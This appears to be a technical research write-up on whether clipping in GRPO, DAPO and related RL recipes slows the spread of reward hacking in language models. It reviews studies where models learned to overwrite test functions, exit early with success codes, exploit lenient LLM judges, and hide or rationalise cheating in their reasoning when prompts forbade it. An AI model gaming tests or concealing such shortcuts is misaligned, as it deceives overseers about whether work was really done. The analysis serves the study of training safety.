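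Rollout quality can't explain the difference between the two models, because both were trained on the same rollouts. Likewise, two models trained on the same rewarded violation, with the same clip, might adopt it at quite different speeds.

The dispute matters for a new violation mainly because Shao and colleagues' mechanism would give common behavior an extra advantage over rare behavior. If Chen and colleagues are right, that advantage is too small to rely on. But neither group measured a violation, and random rewards differ from a loophole in an important way.

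### What a low average can hide

Random rewards push a token's probability up in one step and down in another, whereas a loophole rewards the same behavior every time. Suppose each step changes a token's log-probability by 0.02. If every step pushes upwards, the ratio passes the bound of 1.2 on the tenth step. If the directions are random, the typical change after ten steps is only about 0.06, a ratio of 1.07, and the typical drift takes roughly 80 steps to reach the bound. A run with random rewards may therefore show much less clipping than a run with a loophole. The general figure of below 1% isn't limited to random rewards, so this objection is weaker against it.

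An average over all tokens is also a poor measure of clipping on the few that matter. In a 4,096-token response, an activation rate of 0.1% means the clip activates on about four tokens. Suppose a violation depends on one branching token and appears in 1% of responses. Even if the clip removed that token's gradient every time, the overall rate would rise by only 0.00024 percentage points. Clipping could therefore be slowing the violation substantially without visibly changing the average.

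The 17-to-1 estimate has a similar weakness. One seventeenth of the signal from a 4,096-token response equals the contribution of about 240 tokens, far more than a simple violation needs. The estimate also compares values of the objective rather than gradients. In the earlier example, where a token has a ratio of 1.3, clipping lowers the objective by 8%, from 2.25 to 2.08, but removes the token's gradient completely. Finally, the calculation uses the optimizer's learning rate as if it directly set the change in token log-probabilities. In a real network the learning rate applies to the weights, and the resulting change in probabilities can be much larger.

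Experiments that remove the clip suggest it matters more than its activation rate implies. When Zhang and colleagues took two optimizer steps per batch on Countdown, GRPO became unstable without clipping. Removing the correction for stale rollouts while keeping the clip had little effect. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) also reports that, at ε = 0.2, training worked about equally well with or without the correction, but a version without clipping collapsed. In one of Chen and colleagues' own unclipped runs, a Llama model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH500 within 100 steps before its gradients exploded around step 150.

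In one exception, Zhang and colleagues found that a GRPO variant that doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation remained stable for 300 steps without clipping, which they attribute to its smaller updates. A mechanism that prevents collapse also doesn't necessarily slow the growth of constraint-breaking behavior. Still, the collapses make it hard to argue that clipping is unimportant just because it affects few tokens.

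Reusing batches makes clipping more common, but in the numerical experiments of *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), the clip acted on at most 2.9% of samples when the trainer made several passes over each batch.

Stale rollouts have a similar effect. To save time, some systems generate rollouts with an older version of the policy while training continues. If the ratio compares the current policy with that older version, it includes all the growth since then. A token that has already risen by 20% gets no further upward gradient from those rollouts, even on the first step. With rollouts five batches old, the cap would tighten from roughly 20% growth per batch to roughly 20% per five batches.

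The mismatch between generating and training software described earlier also causes some clipping, but this clipping comes from numerical error, so it may block a violation's gradient in one batch but not in the next. Zhang and colleagues describe a standard implementation that avoids the mismatch by recomputing the old probabilities with the training software, which takes some extra computing time. If the trainer recomputes them with its current weights, the ratios start at 1 again and the extra limit on stale rollouts disappears too.

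### Clip settings in published recipes

Whether clipping could limit the growth depends on the clip bound and the number of optimizer steps per batch, and published recipes vary widely in both.

| Recipe | Highest ratio with upward gradient | Steps per batch | Could the clip limit a one-token violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | No effective limit | 1 | No |
| He and colleagues | No effective limit | 1 | No |
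| *DAPO* | 1.28 | 16 | Yes, after the first step |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, first stage | 11 | 16 | Only after an elevenfold rise |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, example | 1.2, averaged over the response | 4 | Hardly ever |

Zhang and colleagues also use recipes in which the cap could bind, with two steps per batch for Countdown and four for mathematics.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes setting ε to 10, fifty times the common value, in the first reinforcement learning stage of the final model. At this setting, a token keeps its upward gradient until its probability has risen by a factor of 11. The lower edge of the band is −9, which no ratio can reach, so there is no limit on downward changes. A one-token violation could go from 0.09% to half of all responses in three batches without exceeding the cap.

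DeepSeek explains that a lower clip ratio can cut off the gradients of a significant number of tokens and reduce performance, while a higher one may make training unstable. This is some of the best evidence that an ordinary clip would limit updates in a large training run. It also shows why a developer might loosen the clip until it offers little protection against violations.

The example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) takes four steps per batch with ε = 0.2. It uses GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips the geometric mean of the token ratios over a whole response instead of each token's ratio, so a large change in one token can go unclipped. If one token in a 1,000-token response becomes ten times as likely and the others don't change, the mean ratio is only 1.002, and ε would have to be about a hundred times smaller for the clip to act. With ordinary GRPO and the same settings,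 the clip could act on that token from the second step onwards.

The table shows that a recipe can include PPO-style clipping and still place almost no limit on a one-token violation. It isn't a survey of current practice, since most of its entries are research recipes and *DeepSeek-R1* dates from January 2025. DeepSeek's own precautions against reward hacking concerned which rewards it used and for how long. It avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks, and in the second stage it used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

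## How fast violations have spread in recorded training runs

If clipping limited a one-token violation to 20% growth per batch, the violation would take at least 35 batches to spread from 0.09% of responses to half of them. Runs that started at 0.09% took two to three times as long, even though clipping was inactive. Their average growth was well below 20% per batch, but violations may have spread much faster for short periods.

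### The run_tests() loophole

Wong and colleagues built their coding environment from problems on LeetCode, a website for practicing programming interviews. At each training step, Qwen3-4B wrote 16 solutions to each of 16 problems from a set of 992. The prompt named run_tests() but did not show the function or explain that the model could replace it to get any answer approved.

In every observed run without a countermeasure, exploits began to outnumber correct answers after about 80 to 100 steps. At step 200, the end of training, the models exploited the loophole in 79% of their responses to new problems. In another 14%, they solved the problem correctly and overwrote the test function anyway. The evaluation prompts used other names for the function, such as verify_answer, so the models had learned a more general exploit than overwriting a function named run_tests.

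Going from 0.09% to 50% takes average growth of 8.2% per step over 80 steps, or 6.5% over 100. The 50% endpoint is an assumption, because if most responses are simply wrong, exploits can outnumber correct answers without reaching 50%. A 25% endpoint would lower the averages only slightly, to 7.3% over 80 steps and 5.8% over 100.

If the violation had grown this evenly, a 20% cap would never have affected it. Even growth is unlikely, though, because most early steps contain no attempt. If the rate hardly moved for the first part of the run, the rise that followed must have been steeper:

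| Steps in which the rate rises from 0.09% to 50% | Average growth per step |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6.5% |
| 80 | 8.2% |
| 50 | 13.5% |
| 35 | 19.8% |
| 20 | 37% |
| 10 | 88% |

If the policy spent 60 steps finding the loophole and 20 steps adopting it, a working cap would have slowed the adoption considerably. The reported step counts don't show whether this happened, but they do show that violations can grow slowly on average without the clip slowing them.

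### Spread from one problem to another

With 16 problems per step, one pass over all 992 takes 62 steps. By step 80 to 100, the trainer has used each problem only once or twice, so most of the increase on any given problem must come from training on other problems.

Clipping does not directly limit how much a violation grows on problems outside the current batch, because the trainer computes probability ratios only for tokens in the batch. Suppose an update makes the model 15% more likely to overwrite run_tests() on the 16 sampled problems and 40% more likely to do so on a problem outside the batch. No ratio passes the clip limit of 1.2, so clipping has no effect. When the other problem is sampled later, the old policy used to compute its ratios already includes the 40% increase.

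The 35-batch figure assumes that the cap holds on every prompt, which clipping can't guarantee. Growth on similar problems may well be about as large as on the sampled ones, in which case the cap would roughly hold for them too. But a violation that generalizes easily could spread faster than the cap would allow.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) models this spread using 325 recorded runs across 33 training recipes. All but 20 used the run_tests() loophole, with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The paper defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts show hacking. Correct solutions count as hacking if they come with a harmful test function, such as one that would also approve a placeholder answer.

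Their simulator doesn't train a language model. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of three outcomes: a correct solution, a hack, and anything else. At each simulated step, it draws rollouts for the scheduled problems, weights each one by its reward relative to others from the same problem, and then updates the probabilities for all problems:

new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β

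Both α and β depend on the rollouts just drawn. α strengthens or weakens tendencies that a problem already has, while β adds new ones. The working version applies this rule to Δ, which measures how far training has shifted the logit of an outcome from its starting value. Leaving out a smoothing term, it is:

change in Δ = η × (A × Δ + b)

η follows the learning rate, and A and b correspond to α and β. Since Δ starts at zero, A × Δ is also zero at first, so only b can start a violation on a problem. After that, a positive A accelerates the growth.

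The simulator links problems by giving each one a sender vector and a receiver vector for correct solutions, and another pair for hacks. It averages the sender vectors of the sampled rollouts, weighted by their relative rewards, and takes the dot product of that average with every problem's receiver vector. A single rewarded hack can therefore raise the probability of hacking on hundreds of problems, most of them outside the batch. Deng and colleagues estimated the strength of these links by fitting the vectors to the recorded runs.

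Under the rule, a violation can also spread slowly at first and then quickly. Suppose a violation starts at a rate of 0.09% on some problem, η × b is 0.02 and η × A is 0.05 at every step, and nothing else changes. Its rate is 0.17% after 20 steps, 1.0% after 40, 5.6% after 50 and 51% after 60.

In this example, growth first exceeds 20% per step after step 46, when the violation rate is 2.6%. Capping growth at 20% from then on would delay onset from step 60 to step 63. The two coefficients are invented, but the example illustrates that when growth accelerates gradually, the cap starts to limit growth only after most of the time to onset has passed.

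Deng and colleagues also used b in a second environment to find the problems most likely to trigger hacking on other problems. The prompt there asked for minimal code, and the reward accepted any solution that passed the examples shown. Many early responses passed the examples with ordinary but incorrect code. Hard-coding the answers was much rarer at first but eventually dominated training. The problem with the largest estimated influence produced code that returned memorized answers for three particular inputs and 0 for everything else. A trainer who only counts hacks per problem could miss the ones that contribute most to later spread.

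### What moved the onset

The recipes in the *SimHack* dataset differ in learning rate, rollouts per prompt, prompt order, choice of problems and strength of the KL penalty, but not in the clip bound. The settings also limit the overall size of the gradient, but this is separate from ratio clipping.

The clip may never have taken effect. The dataset contains about 256 rollouts for each "optimization step", and 256 is also the default batch size. If an optimization step is a single weight update, each batch was used for only one update, so the probability ratios stayed at 1, inside the clipping range.

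Most runs used a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵, but one of the eight recipes chosen for the main test used 3 × 10⁻⁵. Predictions from the simulator and from a sample of real runs both matched that recipe's median onset exactly. Deng and colleagues record the final step as the onset for any run that never reaches onset, so the most likely explanation is that none of these runs did.

A rough calculation supports this. If growth per step is proportional to the learning rate, the lower rate would delay an onset at step 80 to 100 until step 187 to 233. Most of that range is past step 193, the average length of the 4-billion-parameter runs with this loophole. A lower learning rate presumably also slows learning of the intended task, which is the same drawback a tighter clip has.

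Increasing the number of rollouts per prompt from 16 to 32 or 64 can make hacking start earlier. Deng and colleagues attribute this to a larger sample being more likely to contain a rare hack. If 0.09% of rollouts attempt the hack and each step uses 16 prompts, the chance of at least one attempt in a step is 21% with 16 rollouts per prompt, 37% with 32 and 60% with 64.

The advantage formula adds to this. Among G rollouts for one prompt, a lone success has an advantage of √(G−1), and averaging over the group divides its weight by G. If a violation has a small probability p and nothing else passes, the expected push towards it is about Gp × √(G−1)/G, or p√(G−1). This roughly doubles when G rises from 16 to 64. But a step with 64 rollouts per prompt uses four times as many rollouts as a step with 16, so a violation that appears after fewer steps may not appear after fewer total rollouts.

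**Prompt order.** Trainers often order problems from easy to hard. In these experiments, that order led to earlier hacking than many alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that it concentrates hard problems late in training, where correct solutions are rare and compete little with hacks. This fits the earlier result that an easier problem set delayed or prevented hacking.

They then designed new orders by hand to delay hacking, picked four that looked promising in the simulator, and tested them in real training. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four simpler orders, including a random one and the easy-first one. Before hacking began, accuracy was a relative 4.7% higher, counting only correct solutions without hacks. The delay therefore didn't come from slower learning overall, as it would with a lower learning rate.

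A growth cap would have to be very tight to match this. If a violation that normally takes 80 to 100 steps to reach half of all responses took 96.6% longer, its average growth would fall to between 3.3% and 4.1% per step. Limiting a one-token violation to that rate would require an ε of about 0.03 or 0.04 instead of 0.2.

Repeated runs of the same recipe also varied widely. When Deng and colleagues used five real runs to predict the median onset of five others with identical settings, the average error was 23.5%. The simulator, fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, had an error of 11.3% for the larger one. Comparing two clip bounds with five runs each could easily miss a 20% delay. The simulator was never used to predict the effect of a different clip, so its accuracy isn't evidence that clipping is unimportant.

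### How much the starting rate matters

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied a task similar to the test-editing example. The model gets one file with a Countdown arithmetic puzzle and another that tests its answer. It can solve the puzzle, change the puzzle's numbers, or rewrite the test so that it always passes.

Only two of eight models learned to exploit the tests when they went straight into reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini model that had passed their tests, including the 1.2% that passed by cheating. The fine-tuned models still cheated in almost none of their responses, but several learned to exploit the tests within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Cheating peaked at 80% to 90% in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B but stayed near zero throughout in Llama-3.1-8B.

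A follow-up experiment with three smaller models used 2,000 fine-tuning examples in every case, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheating solutions. In all three models, hacking started latest when the share was 5%. For Llama-3.2-3B, the hacking rate eventually reached about 80% at every share, so the share changed only how soon hacking took over. For the other two models, the final rate was also lower at 5%.

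More exposure to cheating leads to earlier onset when the model and training recipe stay the same, but differences between models and recipes can outweigh this effect. The finding is therefore compatible with Deng and colleagues' result, in which one policy with a higher initial hacking rate took longer to reach onset than a policy with a lower one.

### Predicting which loophole spreads first

A violation's starting rate matters only if the reward accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two into a measure called exposure:

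exposure = responses per step × share that use the exploit × chance that the reward accepts it

Exposure is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training. If 2% of the 256 responses in a step are exploits and 60% of those are rewarded, exposure is about 3.1.

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on math problems, with another language model judging whether its answers were correct. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The policy almost never produced these on its own, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples that included 14 kinds of worthless answer, each making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples.

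An exploit counted as having taken hold once its rate had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations, a much lower threshold than half of all rollouts. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs. The exploit with the highest exposure took hold first in all 12. The exploit with the highest judge acceptance rate took hold first in 6 of them, and the one the policy produced most often did so in only 2.

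Across these runs, the time until an exploit took hold was roughly proportional to one over its exposure, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the time. If clipping had limited the spread by capping growth at 20% per batch, doubling the starting rate would have saved only about four batches, the time a doubling takes at that growth rate. The results instead fit a model in which an exploit takes hold after earning a certain number of rewards, though that number ranged from 234 to 804.

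Judging by the individual figures, growth also seems to have been slower than the cap allows. The lowest exposure of any exploit that took hold was 1.92, or 0.75% of responses. Growing at 20% per batch, that exploit could have gained 5 percentage points in 12 batches. But exploits that came first earned rewards at no more than 2.6 times their initial rate on average, so this exploit needed at least 47 steps to earn even 234 rewards.

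If the rate had grown by a constant percentage from 0.75% to 5.75%, it would have averaged about 3.3 times its initial value. The observed average was at most 2.6 times the initial value, so the rate must have stayed low for longer and then risen more sharply late in the period.

Lyu and colleagues used clip bounds of 0.2 below and 0.28 above in every run. The results therefore provide little evidence about what would happen under other bounds, but they make it unlikely that these bounds were the main limit on the growth of violations.

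The 1.92 threshold doesn't transfer to other settings. In the run_tests() environment, the initial exposure would have been only about 0.23 even if every attempt had succeeded, yet the loophole took over within 100 steps. One likely reason is that the learning rate was 70 times as high there. But the two learning rates aren't directly comparable, because the run_tests() experiment trained a small set of added weights, which usually requires a higher rate.

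Exposure also did not predict exploitation on easy problems. Exploits with exposures as high as 9.4 never took hold there, but exploits took hold in 12 of the 21 corresponding runs on hard problems. The judges accepted 19% to 23% of early responses on the hard problems and 61% to 67% on the easy ones, so each accepted exploit got about 2.6 times as much advantage on the hard ones. This is the strongest experimental support for the earlier point that GRPO reinforces violations most where honest success is rare. The two sets of problems came from different sources, but the gap in advantage remained among problems from the same source.

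Blocking one exploit delayed the spread of exploits only briefly. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the exploit that had dominated before. A different exploit spread instead, 10 steps later in one run and 20 steps later in the other. Even without such a rule, an exploit that the judge accepted more often sometimes overtook the first one to spread.

### When the prompt forbids the shortcut

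Most of these runs had no explicit ban on the shortcut. A ban could slow the spread by making the first attempts rarer, or the model could learn to ignore the ban as easily as it learns the exploit.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute gave models hard programming problems and a system prompt that described three ways to cheat and told the models not to use them. One way was to exit the program with a success code before the tests could fail. The researchers trained four models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, at three strengths of the KL penalty. All four learned to cheat under most of the three penalty strengths.

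Violations spread in these runs even though they used DAPO on rollouts that were one update old, which meant the clip could have acted as early as the first optimizer step.

In a separate comparison, Golechha and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with six different endings to the system prompt. Some encouraged cheating, one forbade it and another described it as misaligned. The model learned to cheat in every case, soonest when the prompt included a request to cheat. They ran each ending only once, and onset varies so much between identical runs that the smaller differences in timing may be due to chance.

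*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in four other models trained for 500 steps with GRPO. The prompts described the same three exploits under five framings, which ranged from requesting the exploits to prohibiting them. The share of solutions that passed the exploitable tests rose for all four models, while the share that passed a stricter check stayed near zero. Prohibitions delayed the cheating and made it less common but did not prevent it.

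The models' reasoning often hid or disguised the cheating when the prompt discouraged it. When Hu and colleagues questioned one of the models further, it still identified the exploits as reward hacking but presented its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking. Someone who reads only the reasoning during training might therefore notice a forbidden shortcut later than a permitted one.

Adding a ban on hacking after training does little to reduce it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with the run_tests() loophole under a neutral prompt that described it as a programmer. Before training, the model hacked in none of its responses, either under that prompt or under one that explicitly prohibited hacking. The trained models hacked in 49.8% of responses under the neutral prompt and 53.6% under the prohibition, a difference well within the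 variation between runs. Because the ban appeared only in the evaluation, this result doesn't show how quickly a violation spreads when the ban is there from the start.

A ban during training would most likely lower the violation's starting rate. Suppose it cut the initial rate of overwriting run_tests() from 0.09% to 0.009%. With 256 responses per step, the first attempt would appear after about 44 steps on average instead of 5. At 7% growth per step, the rate would then take another 34 steps to reach 0.09%. The onset at 80 to 100 steps is therefore probably too early for a task with an effective ban. Once the policy has learned to ignore the instruction, however, the reward reinforces the violation just as strongly as it would without a ban.

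A ban that describes the exploit may speed up its discovery. Golechha and colleagues also trained models on synthetic documents about the three exploits before reinforcement learning. Two of the four models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, never learned to cheat when the later prompts didn't mention cheating, but both did when the prompt described the exploits and forbade them. A short instruction such as "do not modify the tests" reveals much less than a description of three working exploits, so an ordinary ban could delay cheating for longer than in these experiments.

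## Whether clip-higher speeds violations up

Clip-higher raises the upper clip bound, usually from 0.2 to 0.28, so that training can reinforce rare tokens further in each batch. A newly found violation also depends on rare tokens, so if the upper bound was limiting its growth, raising the bound should let it spread faster. But the same change also helps rare honest solutions and keeps the model's answers more varied, which could slow the violation's spread.

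### Why DAPO loosened only the upper bound

The DAPO researchers introduced clip-higher to prevent entropy collapse, in which a policy quickly settles on giving nearly the same answer every time. In their first runs with PPO and GRPO, entropy fell fast and the answers within some groups were almost identical, so the policy learned little from them.

The upper clipping bound restricts a token at 1% probability far more tightly than one at 90%, so *DAPO* raises it to 0.28 to give unlikely tokens more room. It keeps the lower bound at 0.2 because a looser one would let training push those tokens almost to zero, and the policy would stop sampling them.

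Most of the recipe's gains came from changes other than clip-higher. Plain GRPO scored 30% on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, and the full recipe scored 50%. The researchers added their techniques one after another, and clip-higher raised the score from 36% to 38%. Dynamic sampling, which replaces prompts whose answers all passed or all failed, added eight points.

In later studies, the effects varied with the model and with how far the bound moved. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared clip-higher with GRPO on two models. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tried much looser bounds, and Park and colleagues removed the upper bound.

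| Comparison | Accuracy at 0.2 | Accuracy with a looser upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| *DAPO*, Qwen2.5-32B, AIME 2024 | 36% | 38% at 0.28 |
| Chen, Shi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 24.4% | 30.5% with clip-higher |
| Chen, Shi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 15.9% | 16.5% with clip-higher |
| Hao and colleagues, average over math benchmarks | 44.2% | 43.7% at 0.5, 42.3% at 0.8 |
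| Park and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, four math benchmarks | 38.0% | 38.2% with no upper bound |

*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) tested upper bounds from 0.2 to 0.32. Accuracy rose with the bound in a 4-billion-parameter model, while an 8-billion-parameter model did best at 0.28 and showed no steady gain. Raising the bound moderately therefore seems to help some models and make little difference to others. All of these tests used mathematics problems, and none measured violations.

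### How much faster the bound allows a violation to grow

If a one-token violation starts in 0.09% of responses, clip-higher cuts the minimum time for it to reach half of all responses from 35 batches to 26. Replacing 1.2 with 1.28 in the earlier growth-cap calculation gives ln(556)/ln(1.28) = 6.32/0.247 = 25.6. After 26 batches, the violation could appear in up to 55% of responses, compared with 10% under the ordinary bound.

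| Upper clip bound | Minimum batches, one unlikely token | Minimum batches, two unlikely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 35 | 18 |
| 0.28 | 26 | 13 |
| 0.32 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 11 | 6 |

Raising the upper clip limit from 0.2 to 0.28 shortens the minimum time by 26%, apart from rounding, whatever the starting rate. These are minimum times, and they assume the clip holds exactly at its bound.

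Real updates move the ratio in discrete steps, so the effect of loosening the bound could be larger than 26% or could be zero. If each rewarded violation in a batch raises the log-probability of its branching token by 0.10, the ratio is 1.22 after two of them. A bound of 0.2 blocks the update from the third, while a bound of 0.28 allows it, and the ratio rises to 1.35. If this happens in every batch, the violation reaches half of all responses in 22 batches instead of 32. But if each rewarded violation adds 0.13, the second one raises the ratio from 1.14 to 1.30, which is past both bounds, so the violation grows equally fast under either.

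Unequal bounds also matter when early attempts at a violation sometimes fail, because the branching token may become more likely in one batch and less likely in the next. With both bounds at 0.2, one rise to the upper bound and one fall to the lower bound multiply the token's probability by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. Clip-higher raises the upper bound to 0.28, so the product becomes 1.28 × 0.8 = 1.024. After 20 such pairs of batches, the token would have lost more than half of its probability with equal bounds and gained 61% with clip-higher. The rise and fall would cancel exactly at an upper bound of 0.25.

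This exaggerates the difference, because failures usually have advantages smaller in magnitude than those of rare successes and may not push a token to the lower bound. Still, clip-higher removes a slight downward bias that symmetric clipping creates for tokens with mixed results.

The clipped update uses only a token's advantage and its probability ratio, so it does not depend on why the token earned its reward. Both values can be the same for a token that is part of an insight and a token that is part of a violation.

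Chen, Shi and colleagues point out that a uniformly high bound also lets tokens that are already common keep gaining probability. This would slightly shorten the last stage of a violation's growth. A one-token violation that appears in just over half of all responses needs at least three more batches to reach 100% at a bound of 0.28, and at least four at 0.2. They propose a bound that shrinks as a token's probability rises.

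### Clipping, entropy and the supply of violations

The looser bound could also speed up violations by making the policy sample more of them. A branching token with a probability of 0.09% has log-odds of about −7.0. If the policy becomes more varied and the token's log-odds move a tenth of the way to zero, its probability doubles to 0.18%. With 256 responses per step, this raises the chance of at least one attempt in a step from 21% to 37%. If the log-odds instead fall by the same amount, as they might during entropy collapse, the probability halves.

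Whether clip-higher speeds violations up depends on how clipping changes entropy. Park and colleagues find that upper clipping lowers entropy and lower clipping raises it.

Language models are usually confident about the next token, and an upper clip of 0.2 cannot limit a token whose probability is already above 0.833. The upper clip therefore removes gradient that would have made rare tokens more likely, but does not limit the dominant token. The lower clip protects rare tokens, because once a rare token with a negative advantage has lost 20% of its probability, the clip removes the gradient that would lower it further.

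This effect depends on the distribution being lopsided. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the most likely token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. When Park and colleagues started from a randomly initialized network, whose predictions are nearly uniform, clipping did not raise or lower entropy.

They also ran a controlled test of the mechanism. After one ordinary update to Qwen2.5-3B, they copied the model, the optimizer's running averages and the training batch. They made the second update from this copy four times, with neither clip, only the upper clip, only the lower clip, and both. Turning on the upper clip lowered entropy by about 0.0015, and turning on the lower clip raised it by about 0.0006. Everything else was identical, so clipping must have caused the differences. The effect of one update is tiny, but it could add up over the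 thousands of updates in a run.

Experiments over whole runs mostly agree that clip-higher keeps entropy higher, but not on how much. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), an upper bound of 0.28 prevented entropy collapse and even raised entropy. Removing both bounds left entropy lower than clip-higher did and didn't fully prevent collapse, which fits the theory that the lower clip protects rare tokens. Loosening only the lower bound to 0.28 produced the worst collapse, which supports DAPO's decision to keep that bound unchanged.

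Removing the upper clip had a weaker effect when Park and colleagues trained with real rewards rather than random ones. Entropy stayed higher than with ordinary clipping but still fell over the run. They attribute the fall to the reward, since training suppresses incorrect lines of reasoning regardless of the clip. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of reinforcement learning projects, likewise reports that clip-higher delayed entropy collapse for a long time but did not prevent it.

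Part of the disagreement may come from researchers measuring at different points in training. Hao and colleagues found that entropy fell early in training at every upper clipping bound they tried. It kept falling with small bounds, but with large ones it rebounded late in the run and continued to rise.

Entropy would do little to help a violation that the policy finds in the first few dozen steps, because entropy is falling then at any clipping bound. A violation that the policy never samples early on could first appear during this rebound, when the people running the training may have stopped reading rollouts closely. Hao and colleagues also explain that very high entropy makes the policy too random to produce useful reasoning, so many rollouts earn almost no reward. Any violation that still passes would then get an unusually large advantage, because few other answers pass.

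Entropy is a crude guide to how often a policy samples violations because it is averaged over every token. It can rise because the model varies its wording, even if the branching token of a violation stays as rare as before. None of these studies measured how often a particular rare behavior appeared, so the claim that clip-higher leads a policy to sample more violations is plausible but only inferred.

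### Why the looser bound may change little

Loosening the clip makes no difference if the clip never takes effect. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a popular training library, lists one update per batch as the default, and raising the upper bound to 0.28 changes nothing under that setting. It also changes nothing for a violation whose growth stays below 20% per batch for other reasons, as it did on average in the run_tests() experiments.

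How often the clip takes effect also varies between model families. Chen and colleagues, who argued that clipping has little influence under random rewards, point out that trainers can monitor this directly during a run. For the reasons given earlier, a trainer could not tell from a count for the whole batch whether the clip affects a violation, but could log the ratios of the tokens that begin one.

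Where the clip takes effect, clip-higher lets honest solutions grow faster too. An honest repair that starts at 0.09% and depends on one token also needs 26 batches instead of 35. Clip-higher speeds up both behaviors without changing which one wins, and a repair that starts out common keeps almost all of its lead. In the earlier example, honest repairs began at 20% of responses and the violation at 0.09%. With a bound of 0.2, the repairs could take over after 9 batches, with the violation at 0.46%. With a bound of 0.28, they could take over after 7 batches, with the violation at 0.51%.

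That symmetry holds only if clipping limits both behaviors equally, and it may not. Overwriting run_tests() may take only one or two unusual choices, which training rewards nearly every time. Learning to debug involves many small choices whose advantages are positive in some rollouts and negative in others, so their ratios are less likely to reach the bound. If the bound mainly restricts the violation, loosening it will mainly speed up the violation. But the accuracy gains in *DAPO* and in Chen, Shi and colleagues' experiments suggest that the ordinary bound also restricts legitimate learning, at least in mathematics. The central unknown is whether the bound restricts the violation or legitimate learning more in a task with a loophole.

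Greater variety might also preserve honest strategies that compete with violations. In a group of eight, one honest success lowers a lone violation's advantage from 2.65 to 1.73, and three lower it to 1.0. A policy that has collapsed onto a failing approach to a hard problem produces no honest successes.

Park and colleagues' results give this some indirect support. On average over four benchmarks and three training runs, at least one of 32 attempts was correct for 53.5% of problems with the ordinary upper bound and for 58.5% without any upper bound. Removing the bound barely changed average accuracy per attempt, but it left somewhat fewer problems with no honest success in 32 attempts, where a violation would be the only answer to pass.

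But the same result can support the opposite conclusion. More of the model's rare correct answers survived training without the upper clip, so more of its rare violations might survive too. A competing honest answer lowers a violation's advantage without making it negative, so training still reinforces the violation, but less strongly.

### A comparison under an exploitable reward

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It compares DAPO with GRPO by training Qwen3-VL models, which answer questions about images, on a reward designed to be exploited. The reward gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for other answers containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else, with a deduction for long answers. It did not depend on whether the question was harmful, so the best strategy was to answer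 every question with that refusal sentence.

A larger model judged 500 answers from each trained model and counted an answer as reward hacking if, for example, it refused a harmless request. These refusals were not violations, since no instruction forbade them. The comparison covered DAPO, GRPO and RLOO. RLOO scores each rollout against the average of the others in its group.

| Algorithm | Hacking rate, 2B model | Hacking rate, 4B model | Hacking rate, 8B model |
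|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 67.2% | 48.5% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 48–53% across all sizes | 48–53% across all sizes | 48–53% across all sizes |
| RLOO | 67–68% across all sizes | 67–68% across all sizes | 67–68% across all sizes |

In the 2-billion-parameter model, DAPO's reward rose faster than GRPO's and the model ended up hacking at least 14 percentage points more often, which is consistent with clip-higher speeding up exploitation. The 8-billion-parameter model gives little support to the opposing view, that variety protects honest behavior. DAPO had the lowest hacking rate of the three, but the difference is small. With 500 answers, sampling error alone is about two points in either direction, and Yao and colleagues describe DAPO and GRPO as comparable at this size.

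They attribute DAPO's pattern to its separate clip bounds. They say larger models have the capacity to maintain variety under clipping, but small models don't. They also warn that exploration can be harmful when the reward is exploitable, because it helps the policy find better hacks.

The training settings cast doubt on this explanation. Yao and colleagues report in their appendix that the DAPO runs used the "dapo" loss type and a clip range of 0.2, with all other settings the same as for GRPO. They list no separate upper bound. The rewards ran as plugins for Swift, an open-source training toolkit in which the upper bound has its own setting, documented as 0.28 for DAPO. Hugging Face also documents the "dapo" loss type as a change in how training averages over tokens, with the upper bound set separately. Unless Yao and colleagues changed that setting without listing it, clip-higher was off,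 and both DAPO and GRPO clipped at 0.2.

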